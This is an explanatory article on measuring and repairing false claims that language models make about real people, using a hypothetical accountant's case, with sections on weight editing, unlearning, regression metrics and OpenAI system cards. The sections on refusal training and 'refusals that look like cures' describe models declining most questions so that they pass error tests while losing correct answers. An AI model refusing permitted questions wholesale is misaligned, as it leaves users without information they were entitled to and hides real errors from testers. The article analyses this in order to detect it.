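A developer can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer reliably. This prevents many false answers about little-known people, but also some correct ones. It may work only for certain kinds of question. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, declined most open questions about thinly documented facts but did not decline when asked to confirm or reject an answer. A model like this might decline a question about Keller's legal history and then agree with a user who brings up the conviction. The developer also has to train each new model to decline, and may change the balance between answering and declining, as Anthropic seems to have done between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6.

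### Editing the weights

Model editing is an attempt to change a single fact in a model's weights without retraining. The best-known method, ROME (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022), treats one layer of the model as a store of associations. When the model processes "Maria Keller", the layer receives a list of numbers that represents her, called the key (*k*), and multiplies it by a grid of weights (*W*). The result, called the value, carries information that later layers use to continue a sentence about her.

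ROME first looks for a layer with a strong influence on the answer. It then works out a new value, *v*\*, that would make the model continue "At the fraud trial, Maria Keller was" with "a witness". Finally it changes the grid so that Keller's key produces the new value. In its simplest form, the new grid is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. But the change also affects anyone whose key resembles Keller's. For another person with key *q*, the value shifts by a fraction *k*ᵀ*q* / *k*ᵀ*k* of the change. If that fraction is 0.3 for the novelist Maria Keller, her value shifts by 30% of the correction, which can change what the model writes about her. ROME's full formula adjusts the change to disturb common keys less. MEMIT, a 2023 method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.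 AlphaEdit, a newer method, is designed to confine the change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

These methods suit facts with an obvious replacement, such as "witness" for "defendant". The right replacement for an invented story about a charity, a trial and a two-year sentence is less clear. Ren and colleagues found that most methods performed poorly on events that involve several people and details, and almost completely failed as such edits accumulated.

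### Whether edits hold

Early research reported success rates close to 100%, but the tests were lenient. They gave the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, and ignored anything it wrote beyond the length of that answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits more realistically by taking questions a model had got wrong, editing in the right answer, and letting the model reply freely. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7b-chat.

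| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual research test | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Free answer to the same question | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Free answer to a reworded question | 41.1% | 45.0% |
| Free answer after 1,000 edits, made one at a time | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Much of the drop comes from what the model writes after the correct answer. In a separate test on Llama-3-8b, ROME succeeded 95.4% of the time when the researchers cut off the answer at the expected length, and 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that 1 April ends at noon on 2 April. A model could likewise call Keller a witness in one sentence and describe her prison term in the next. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter rule that would catch this, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer appears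 in the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and the old one doesn't.

Edited models also do worse when the form of the task changes. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) had them judge whether a statement of the edited fact was true, and success fell sharply for every editing method. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit often answered the direct question correctly but struggled to use the new fact in reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering drifted back to the old fact while reasoning. A user who asks whether a bank should hire Keller may therefore get advice based on a conviction that the model no longer mentions when asked directly.

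An edit may not survive if the developer trains the same weights further, as it might for a minor release. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training, using unrelated tasks such as common-sense questions. After 100 MEMIT edits, training all the weights lowered the edits' success rate from 99% to 98% in GPT-J, but from 86% to 23% in Llama 2. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, a lighter kind of training that adds a small set of new weights lowered it from 93% to 50%.

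When further training erased an edit, the original answer didn't always return. One model had said that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Paris, and the researchers changed this to Philadelphia. After further training, the model answered London. In the examples the researchers read, edits to common words such as "English" tended to survive and edits to rarer terms tended to disappear. If that holds more widely, corrections about obscure people may be less likely to last.

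*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that models lose edited facts more easily than facts from their original training. It suggests this is because the original training text states a fact in many ways, which spreads it through the model, while an edit usually uses one phrasing and changes only a few layers. The old fact may also remain in the model after an edit. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites work by Holmov and colleagues in which disabling less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits.

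Repeated editing can damage the rest of the model. Ren and colleagues explain this by comparing the size of an edit with the normal variation in the model's internal activity. Some directions in that activity hardly vary, so a change that would be negligible elsewhere can be a large disturbance there. If an edit moves the activity by *c* in a direction whose normal variation is *s*, the relative disturbance is |*c*|/*s*. When *c* is 0.01, the disturbance is 1% if *s* is 1 but 1,000% if *s* is 0.001. Ren and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis that further tests could disprove.

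The damage may not show up in the usual tests of edits. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five pairings of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of the five did no better than chance on a general knowledge exam, though the edits still passed their tests. Anand also measured how well edited models decide whether to rely on a document or their own memory for unedited facts. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Heavy editing may therefore also make a model less reliable when it uses retrieved documents.

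Recent results are more encouraging. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) tested several older methods on the latest models in ordinary chat and found that the edits carried over to new questions unexpectedly well, though it adds that nobody yet understands what makes an edit generalise. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores corrections in a separate memory component of the model, where they kept working through 5,000 successive updates. That is about the number of known errors a large developer might have, but the experiment updated a single model and did not test moving the corrections to a new one.

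### Unlearning and corrected training text

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. A common form adjusts the model's weights to make that text less probable, whereas ordinary training makes text more probable. This is usually done while training on other text to preserve the model's abilities.

In Keller's case, the developer would first have to decide what the model should unlearn. If the claim came from a false article, the developer can have the model unlearn that article. If the model wrongly inferred the claim from true reports of the trial, there is no false text to unlearn, and unlearning the reports would remove the fact that Keller was an expert witness.

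The forgetting is often easy to reverse. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes reversible from irreversible forgetting, and cites several studies in which further training on harmless, unrelated text quickly restored what a model had supposedly forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures largely to sentence structure. If so, training on biographies of other accountants might bring back a claim about Keller even if none mentions her. A developer that relies on unlearning should rerun the regression test after every later round of training, however unrelated it seems.

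The effect of correcting the training text depends on when the developer does it. If a model has already learned the falsehood, further training on correct text may leave it confirming both versions, as in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues. They note that their training text never included a statement that the old answer was wrong. Adding explicit denials might help, but they didn't test this.

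If the developer removes a false article before training a model from scratch, the model can't learn the claim from that article. This repair comes closest to ensuring that the claim is absent from the model, and it benefits every later model trained on the cleaned text. But the developer has to find every copy of the article and keep new copies out each time it collects web text. Cleaning the text also does little to prevent errors that the model produces by guessing.

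### Withdrawing the model

A developer can also stop offering a model. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, which were allegations of rape according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) says that Gemma also supplied links to fake news articles. At an earlier Senate hearing, Blackburn had questioned a Google representative over Gemma's claims about Robby Starbuck.

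By 3 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use the model through the API, so the withdrawal removed one way to access the model without changing the model itself. Blackburn wrote to Google again on 21 November to say it had not properly addressed her concerns.

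Gemma is an open-weights model, as the local news outlet WTMA notes, so Google could not have withdrawn it completely even if it had closed the API. Copies people had already downloaded run on their own computers without contacting Google. The one advantage for tracking is that outside testers with a copy can still ask the old model the same questions and compare its answers with those of its successors.

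### How repairs carry over to a new release

The table shows what each repair can achieve and what happens to it when the developer replaces the model. The entries on new weights are mostly inferences from how the repairs work, because the experiments on edits and unlearning followed a single model through further training.

| Repair | What it can fix | Main drawback | In a new release |
|---|---|---|---|
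| Blocking a name in the app | What users see | Blocks namesakes and true answers | Keeps working until someone removes it |
| Retrieving stored corrections | What the product produces when the lookup works | Slower answers, missed lookups | Carries over with the store |
| Standing instructions | What the product produces | Room for only a few corrections | Carries over if copied, but needs retesting |
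| Training the model to decline | What the model produces, for some kinds of question | Fewer correct answers | Needs repeating, and the balance may change |
| Editing weights | What the model produces, for some kinds of question | Can damage other abilities | May fade with further training, and disappears with new weights |
| Unlearning | What the model produces, and perhaps what it holds | Can remove true facts too | May reverse with further training, and disappears with new weights |
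| Correcting training text | What the model produces, and what it holds if trained from the start | Hard to find every copy, little help with guesses | Carries over if the text stays clean |
| Withdrawing the model | What users see on the closed route | Users lose the model | No effect on the new model |

In Keller's case, the developer used further training to fix Model 1.1, and the claim came back in Model 2.0. A stored correction would probably have protected most users of Model 2.0 while the developer repeated the training, so it is a sensible first step for serious errors. The developer should still test the model with the correction switched off and record that result separately. Otherwise the history would show the error as absent as long as the stored correction worked, and nobody would know whether the model itself had improved.

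## Measuring persistence, recurrence and regression

Record 0417 tracks one error through three releases. A developer with hundreds of records also needs totals showing how many old errors a new release still makes and how many repaired ones have come back. These totals are easy to calculate, but a tester who samples too few answers can conclude that nearly all of an unchanged model's errors are gone.

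### The procedure

To compare an old release with a new one, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Choose the records, and fix each one's core claim, threshold and severity before seeing any answers from the new release.
2. Write about six prompts for each record. Some should be neutral, some should ask about the false claim directly, and some should set a task in which it might come up, such as advice on hiring. Show half of them to the engineers who repair errors, and keep the other half secret.
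3. Put every prompt to both releases the same number of times, on the same day and under the same settings.
4. Grade each answer as asserting the core claim, denying it, declining to answer, or off-topic. Off-topic answers say nothing either way or concern someone else. The grader should not know which release produced an answer.
5. Calculate each record's reproduction rate in each release, and mark the error present or absent.
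6. Count the errors that persisted, disappeared or returned, and test every record whose result changed again with new answers.

Six prompts with 50 answers each give 300 answers per record per release, so testing 200 records on the two releases takes 120,000 answers.

Testing for a known error takes more than one prompt, because an update can change the answers to one wording and not another. Ma and colleagues treated each pair of five GPT-3.5 models as a possible update and tested each pair with four prompts. In 55% of the updates, accuracy rose with some prompts and fell with others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that one of its prompts produced far more regressions than another in nearly every model family.

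Testing on the same day matters most when search is on, because the web changes. But answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word, yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that models on companies' servers still give varying answers at that setting. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it attributes this mainly to shifts in server load, which change how many questions the servers process together. A tester should therefore alternate between the two releases rather than finish one before starting the other.

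### The rates and a worked example

For one record in one release, the reproduction rate is

*r* = *a* / *n*

where *n* is the number of answers and *a* is the number that assert the core claim. The error is present if *r* is above the record's threshold.

Let *O* be the set of errors present in the old release, and *N* the set present in the new one. Let *A* be the set of errors that were present in some earlier release but are absent from the old one. Then

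persistence rate = |*O* ∩ *N*| / |*O*|

recurrence rate = |*A* ∩ *N*| / |*A*|

The bars mean "the number of errors in", and ∩ means "in both sets".

Suppose a developer has 200 records, each about a different person. Tests find 120 of the errors in the old release, while the other 80 appeared only in earlier ones. The new release gives these results:

| | Present in new release | Absent from new release | Total |
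|---|---|---|---|
| Present in old release | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Absent from old release | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The persistence rate is 30/120, or 25%, and the recurrence rate is 4/80, or 5%. The number of errors has fallen from 120 to 34, a large improvement. But if the developer published only the total, readers would not see that four people are worse off because the new release makes a false claim about them that the old one had stopped making.

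These rates are exact for the 200 records, apart from testing error, but they are only rough estimates for a larger group of similar errors. The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 33% for persistence and 2% to 12% for recurrence, and they assume that the records are a random sample, which complaints are not.

A rate also depends on which two releases the tester compares. The fraud claim about Maria Keller was present in Model 1.0, absent from Model 1.1 and present again in Model 2.0. It counts as persistent if the tester compares 2.0 with 1.0, but as a recurrence if the tester compares 2.0 with 1.1. A developer that skips a release will miss recurrences like this.

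### Weighting by severity and audience

A plain count treats all errors alike, so a developer can also weight each error by its severity, *s*, and the size of its audience. A reasonable measure of audience is the number of questions asked about the person each month, *q*. Multiplying *q* by the reproduction rate, *r*, gives the expected number of false answers per month. The weighted total is the sum of *s* × *q* × *r* over all the errors present.

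Suppose the developer must choose between two versions of the new release. Version A, the one in the example, has 34 errors, and version B has 40. Serious errors have a weight of 10 and minor ones a weight of 1, and each error appears in 10% of answers.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors about private people (50 questions a month each) | 10 | 3 |
| Serious errors about a national politician (20,000 questions a month) | 0 | 1 |
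| Minor errors (100 questions a month each) | 24 | 36 |
| **Plain count** | **34** | **40** |
| **Weighted by severity** | **124** | **76** |
| **Weighted by severity and audience** | **740** | **20,510** |

Version A does better on the plain count, version B does better with severity weighting, and version A does better with audience weighting. The audience result depends almost entirely on one politician. Under that weighting, a developer could leave the false criminal accusations against all ten private people uncorrected with little effect on the score, although a private person can lose a job if an employer reads one of them. Severity weighting seems the better basis for a release decision, while engineers can use audience to decide which errors to repair first. The developer should set the weights before testing, because weights chosen afterwards could favour either version.

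### How many answers are enough

If a model makes a false claim in a share *r* of its answers, the chance that none of *n* answers contains it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 20 answers will miss the error about 67% of the time.

| Reproduction rate | Chance that 20 answers miss the error | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
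| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The same formula shows the limits of a clean test. If 300 answers contain no false claim, the true rate could still be almost 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean result about 5% of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. Model 1.1 passed its test on Keller with no false answers out of 300, so it may still have been calling her a fraudster in nearly 1% of answers.

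Testing reveals little about errors far below that level. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1/*n*, a sample of *n* answers almost always contains no examples of it, whether it happens once in ten thousand answers or once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution. They estimate the probability of the unwanted output for each prompt and look at the highest probabilities. These grow predictably as the number of prompts increases, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. They studied dangerous outputs, such as help with making chemicals. It is an open question whether the method works for false claims about one person.

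Small samples can also make an unchanged model appear to change. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 maths problems without changing the model. Judged by one answer per problem, at temperature zero, it appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six. With 128 answers per problem, it appeared to have lost one and gained none.

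On a harder set of problems in the same experiments, the model failed to solve 25 in 128 attempts. The unchanged model solved seven of them when tested again, once each. If solving a problem stands for making a false claim, a tester who counted any occurrence as a recurrence would have reported a rate of 28%. Requiring two occurrences excluded all seven, but across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the recurrence rate under that rule was still 5.8%.

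A 2% threshold gives some protection against chance results, but not for errors with rates close to 2%. In a test of 300 answers, an error with a true rate of 3% will count as absent about 20% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% will count as present about 3% of the time. If all 80 absent errors in the worked example really had a rate of 1%, two or three of them would seem to return even if the model had not changed. The four recurrences might therefore be mostly noise. To find out, the tester can collect 1,500 new answers for each. An error with a rate of 1% would appear about 15 times and would hardly ever pass the 2% threshold, which is now 30 answers.

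Xu and colleagues recommend a statistical test for each problem instead of a simple cut-off. They combined eleven runs of the unchanged model, giving 1,408 answers per problem, and tested whether a later result was too high to be due to chance, correcting for testing many problems at once. When they held back each of the eleven runs in turn and tested it as if it came from a new model, the method found no false changes. A developer could use the same test to decide which recurrences to investigate and keep the fixed threshold for its published rates.

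### Why reported errors seem to fix themselves

Most error records begin with a complaint about an answer in which the error happened to appear. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 errors, each reported by a user who saw it once, and each error appears in 5% of answers to its question. If a tester asks each question once more, only about 50 of the errors will reappear, even if the model has not changed. The developer could then wrongly announce that it had fixed 95% of reported errors.

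A tester can detect the mistake by rerunning the old release. If they ask both releases each question once, they will see about 50 errors in each, so the total hasn't changed. Both sets of answers are new, so the original sightings no longer affect the result.

One answer per question is still too few to measure a persistence rate. Only two or three of the 50 errors in the first set will also be among the 50 in the second, so an unchanged model would have a measured persistence rate of 5%. With 300 answers per record and a 2% threshold, about 993 of the 1,000 errors would be present in each release and about 987 in both, giving a rate of about 99%, close to the correct 100%.

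Even with 300 answers, some errors near the threshold count as present in the old release by chance and then seem to disappear. The tester can measure this by running the old release twice, using the first run to identify which errors are present and the second to see how many of them recur when the model hasn't changed. If the second run found 114 of the 120 errors in the worked example, then 95% would represent no change, and the new release's 25% should be compared with that.

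Selection also makes comparisons between companies unfair. Records drawn from complaints about one company's chatbot consist of things that chatbot got wrong, so a rival's model will probably do better on them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that test questions collected to defeat a particular model lowered that model's score disproportionately. Recent benchmarks also use model performance to select questions, dropping those that enough models in a panel answer correctly (*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, 2026). An outside tester should either collect equal numbers of records from every company or compare each company's models only with its own earlier releases.

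### When the old release is no longer available

Companies withdraw models quickly. When Ma and colleagues did their study, four of the five models they used were already due for withdrawal within months. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can rerun it.

The best protection is to test the old release thoroughly while it is still running. The developer or tester should collect a large set of answers for every record, on several different days, and store the answers as well as the rates so that someone can regrade them later. One run is a weak baseline. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, four runs of the unchanged model still gave an unstable estimate of the noise, and about nine gave a fairly steady one. Tests for false claims about people also need repeated runs, though the number may differ.

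A developer can more easily archive the weights with the system prompt and settings, and rerun the old model whenever it needs a comparison. For an answer that relied on search, it also has to save the pages the model retrieved.

If nobody did any of this, the persistence rate can't be recovered. The original complaints are no substitute, because using them would bring back the selection problem. The tester can still report how many known errors are present in the new release and use that count as the first baseline. Running an unchanged downloadable model alongside each test also helps. If its results shift from one test to the next, something in the prompts, grading or equipment has changed, and similar shifts in the other models need rechecking.

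### Regression between model versions

A set of error records can show that an old error has come back, but not that a new release makes false claims about people whom the old release described correctly. Research on model updates has concentrated on these new errors.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested items that are negative flips. To show why this rate matters, the paper compares two image-recognition models that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures. If each model was right on half of those pictures, replacing one with the other would leave accuracy the same but introduce new errors on about 5.2% of all the pictures.

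Mistakes still overlap more than they would by chance. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, two training runs of a smaller model each misclassified about 30% of pictures. If the mistakes had been unrelated, 21% of pictures would have been right in the first run and wrong in the second, but only 6.4% were. The researchers reduced this to 2.4% by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the pictures the old one had classified correctly.

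Updating a language model can also introduce new errors even when overall accuracy barely changes. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained successive versions of several models for particular tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. Their training method reduced such changes by up to 40%.

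That method could help known errors persist. Whenever the model in training predicts a wrong word, the method pulls it towards the old version's prediction, whether or not the old version was right. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new model can't give a correct answer, it should at least make the mistake users are used to, since they may have learned to work around it. This is reasonable for a summarising tool, but Keller can't work around a claim that strangers read about her. The researchers say the method might transfer old biases, but they did not study this.

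They also introduced a stricter measure, which counts every wrong answer from the new model that differs from the old model's answer, including cases where one wrong answer replaces another. It excludes persistent errors, where both models give the same wrong answer.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested real updates of downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In five updates within a model family, the new model lost between 25% and 29% of the answers the old one had got right on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Across all six tests, the losses ranged from 2.6% to 55%. The 55% loss came from a Mistral update that raised the model's accuracy in mathematics by 1.8 points.

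These percentages look larger than earlier ones partly because Sheng and Lu divide by the number of answers the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide by the total number of questions. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 365 answers went from right to wrong. That is 29% of the 1,245 answers that had been right, but 12% of all 3,000 questions. The persistence rate is similar to Sheng and Lu's measure because it divides by the number of errors the old release made.

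Sheng and Lu mainly asked whether a developer could predict which answers would flip. A model's confidence predicted flips fairly well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for some programming tasks, and no other signal worked for every task. Ma and colleagues likewise found that 63.8% of the regressions in their study happened where the model gave the same label in all 20 attempts. A developer therefore can't safely retest only the records where the model's answers seem uncertain.

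Both flip studies scored one answer per question, so some of their flips are noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, estimated the size of this effect by asking 2,000 questions ten times each. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 25% of the changes seen in single answers were within the range of chance, and single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes. Llama 3.1 gained 1.6 points overall, but it reliably improved on about one question in ten and reliably got worse on about one in ten.

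Ma and colleagues argue instead that treating each item as a test is unworkable, because 10.9% of individual predictions in their study went from right to wrong. They would test groups of similar items and count a failure only when a group's average falls by more than a set amount. That suits a filter for toxic comments, where no single comment matters much, but not error records, because an average over 50 accountants would hide the model's answers about any one of them. Asking about each person 300 times solves the same problem by giving each record its own average, though it takes more queries.

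To measure regression as well as persistence, the developer needs control questions that the old release answers correctly, including questions about people who have never complained. The negative flip rate on those questions shows whether the new release has replaced old errors with new ones.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of changes in a chatbot is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

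Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the original test used only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing showed its abilities had declined. Chen and colleagues later used a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. This drop is still large, but much smaller than the original figures suggested.

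Testers can make the same mistake with error records, because the right answer to "Does this person have a conviction?" is always no. A new release that answered no every time would pass all these tests but be wrong about people who do have convictions. Each set of prompts therefore also needs questions with the opposite answer. In Keller's case, the tester can ask about the client's director, whom the court convicted in 2019.

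Chen and colleagues compared two fixed versions. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions every month, and some of them every day, to track changes between announced versions. A developer could run such repeated checks on its most serious records, since a new system prompt or search index can bring an error back without a new model.

### Errors made by the grader

A tester can correct a measured rate for the grading program's mistakes. Let *q*₁ be the share of false claims the program catches and *q*₀ the share of harmless answers it correctly passes. If the true reproduction rate is *r*, the measured rate will be

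*p* = *r* *q*₁ + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) turns this round to estimate the true rate:

*r* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the grader described earlier, *q*₁ is 0.95 and *q*₀ is 0.98. If this grader flags 10.4% of Model 2.0's answers about Keller, the corrected rate is (0.104 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 9%, which matches the true figure. The correction is unreliable at low rates. If the grader flagged 1% of answers, the formula would give about −1%, which means the errors are too few for this grader to measure. A person then has to read the flagged answers.

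People have to label a few hundred answers by hand to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, and reusing those estimates for every release can give misleading results because a grader's accuracy can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a grader's quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident finding that the better model was worse.

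The same thing could happen with two releases. Suppose both make the fraud claim in 10% of answers, but the new one puts it more indirectly ("after the 2019 verdict, Keller rebuilt her career"), so the grader catches only 60% of its false claims instead of 95%. The grader will flag 11.3% of the old release's answers and 7.8% of the new one's. Applying the old correction to both gives rates of 10% and 6.2%, so the developer would report an improvement of more than a third when the true rate hadn't changed. The developer has to hand-label a sample of each new release's own answers.

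### Secret prompts

Engineers who know the test prompts can repair the answers to those prompts and little else, even if they don't intend to. If they train a model on correct answers to prompts A to C and rerun the test until it passes, they will keep whichever repair does best on those prompts. Such a repair can be as narrow as in the edited models described earlier, which gave the right answer to one wording and the old answer to another.

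Half of the prompts are kept from the engineers to detect repairs that work only on the prompts they can see. If the fraud claim appears in none of the answers to the open prompts but in 8% of the answers to the secret ones, the repair has taught the model to avoid the error on the open prompts without removing it elsewhere. The published reproduction rate should then come from the secret prompts. The open prompts are still useful for studying how the error arises.

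Secret prompts become less useful the more they are used. The engineers learn a little each time the test team reports that a repair has failed on them, and after enough attempts they can find a repair that passes by chance. The team can limit this by reporting only pass or fail, and only for versions the developer seriously intends to release. It also has to keep the prompts and answers out of the logs that the developer uses for training.

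The team will eventually need new prompts, but changing them between two releases would spoil the comparison. It can avoid this by running the new prompts on the old release as well. If the old release is no longer available, the team should run the old and new prompts on the current one, so that later tests have a baseline for both.

### Refusals that look like cures

A release that declines most questions about Keller can pass the test while its other answers are no better than before. To detect this, the tester can calculate a second rate that leaves refusals out:

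*r*′ = *a* / (*n* − *d*)

where *d* is the number of answers that decline. If 285 of 300 answers decline and 3 of the other 15 assert the fraud claim, *r* is only 1%, but *r*′ is 20%, the same as Model 1.0's reproduction rate.

With only 15 answers left, *r*′ is very uncertain, and the tester may have to collect thousands more to estimate it precisely. Asking for a profile or a summary often helps, because a model that declines a direct question about someone's criminal record may still write about the person.

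For Keller, a refusal is much better than an accusation, so recording the error as absent is fair. The history should also note "mostly declines", because a model's willingness to answer can change within months. Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March.

Users also lose correct answers when a model refuses questions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats this as a form of regression. It trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, and limits how many previously correct answers the model may lose. A developer can apply the same idea to its control questions. If the new release declines 95% of questions about Keller and 90% of those about the convicted director, it has probably stopped discussing criminal records in general. The developer should then count the lost answers about the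 director as regressions.

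## What developers and outside testers measure now

A published test could show whether a new model still wrongly calls Maria Keller a convicted fraudster only if it asked about her, asked each release the same questions and reported her result separately. Most existing tests report averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. The closest published practice is OpenAI's testing of new models on conversations in which users had complained of factual errors.

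### OpenAI's tests on conversations that users flagged

OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards, which report how it tested a model before release. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has the fullest description of the method. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer. It does the same with two other sets of prompts, one typical of conversations with many factual claims and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

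A second language model with web access then looks for factual errors in the answers. OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain at least one error. It warns that the prompts are deliberately hard, so neither rate describes ordinary use of ChatGPT.

Per-claim and per-answer error rates can show very different amounts of improvement for the same model. OpenAI reported that claims by GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The company attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. Suppose an old model makes 20 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, while a new one makes 25 and gets 3.85% wrong, a 23% lower error rate. If the errors are independent, 64% of the old model's answers and 62.5% of the new model's will contain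 at least one.

The 23% figure is also hard to interpret. A claim that is already right more than 81% of the time can't become 23% more likely to be right, so OpenAI may mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%.

In July 2026 OpenAI added a measure that comes much closer to measuring persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on whether the model made any error in a flagged conversation and whether it reproduced the specific error the user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, uses both measures again. The table gives the results on flagged conversations that OpenAI has stated in words or numbers. OpenAI shows the reproduction rates in charts and gives only the direction of change in the text.

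| Release (2026) | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | Earlier models | Hallucinations down 22.5% with web search and 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers with an error 3% less frequent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; flagged errors reproduced "significantly less often" |
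| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates down roughly 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates down roughly 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; flagged errors significantly less likely to reappear |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Substantially fewer errors; flagged errors less likely to reappear |

The March figures come from eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, and the 37.3% from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the July card, reports the August results. OpenAI again used the three sets of prompts and the two general error rates, but the update's text doesn't mention whether the models reproduced the flagged errors.

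The successive error reductions reported for the everyday ChatGPT model, 22.5%, 37.3% and 60%, can't be reliably combined into a total. Multiplying them through would leave 19% of the original errors, but the first figure applies to answers with web search, the second counts claims, and OpenAI doesn't state whether it used the same flagged conversations each time. For its safety tests, OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the graders, prompts and other details change.

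The August update also shows why a record needs more than a model's name. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex. Two different models were therefore in use under the same name, and OpenAI distinguishes them in the card by adding the month.

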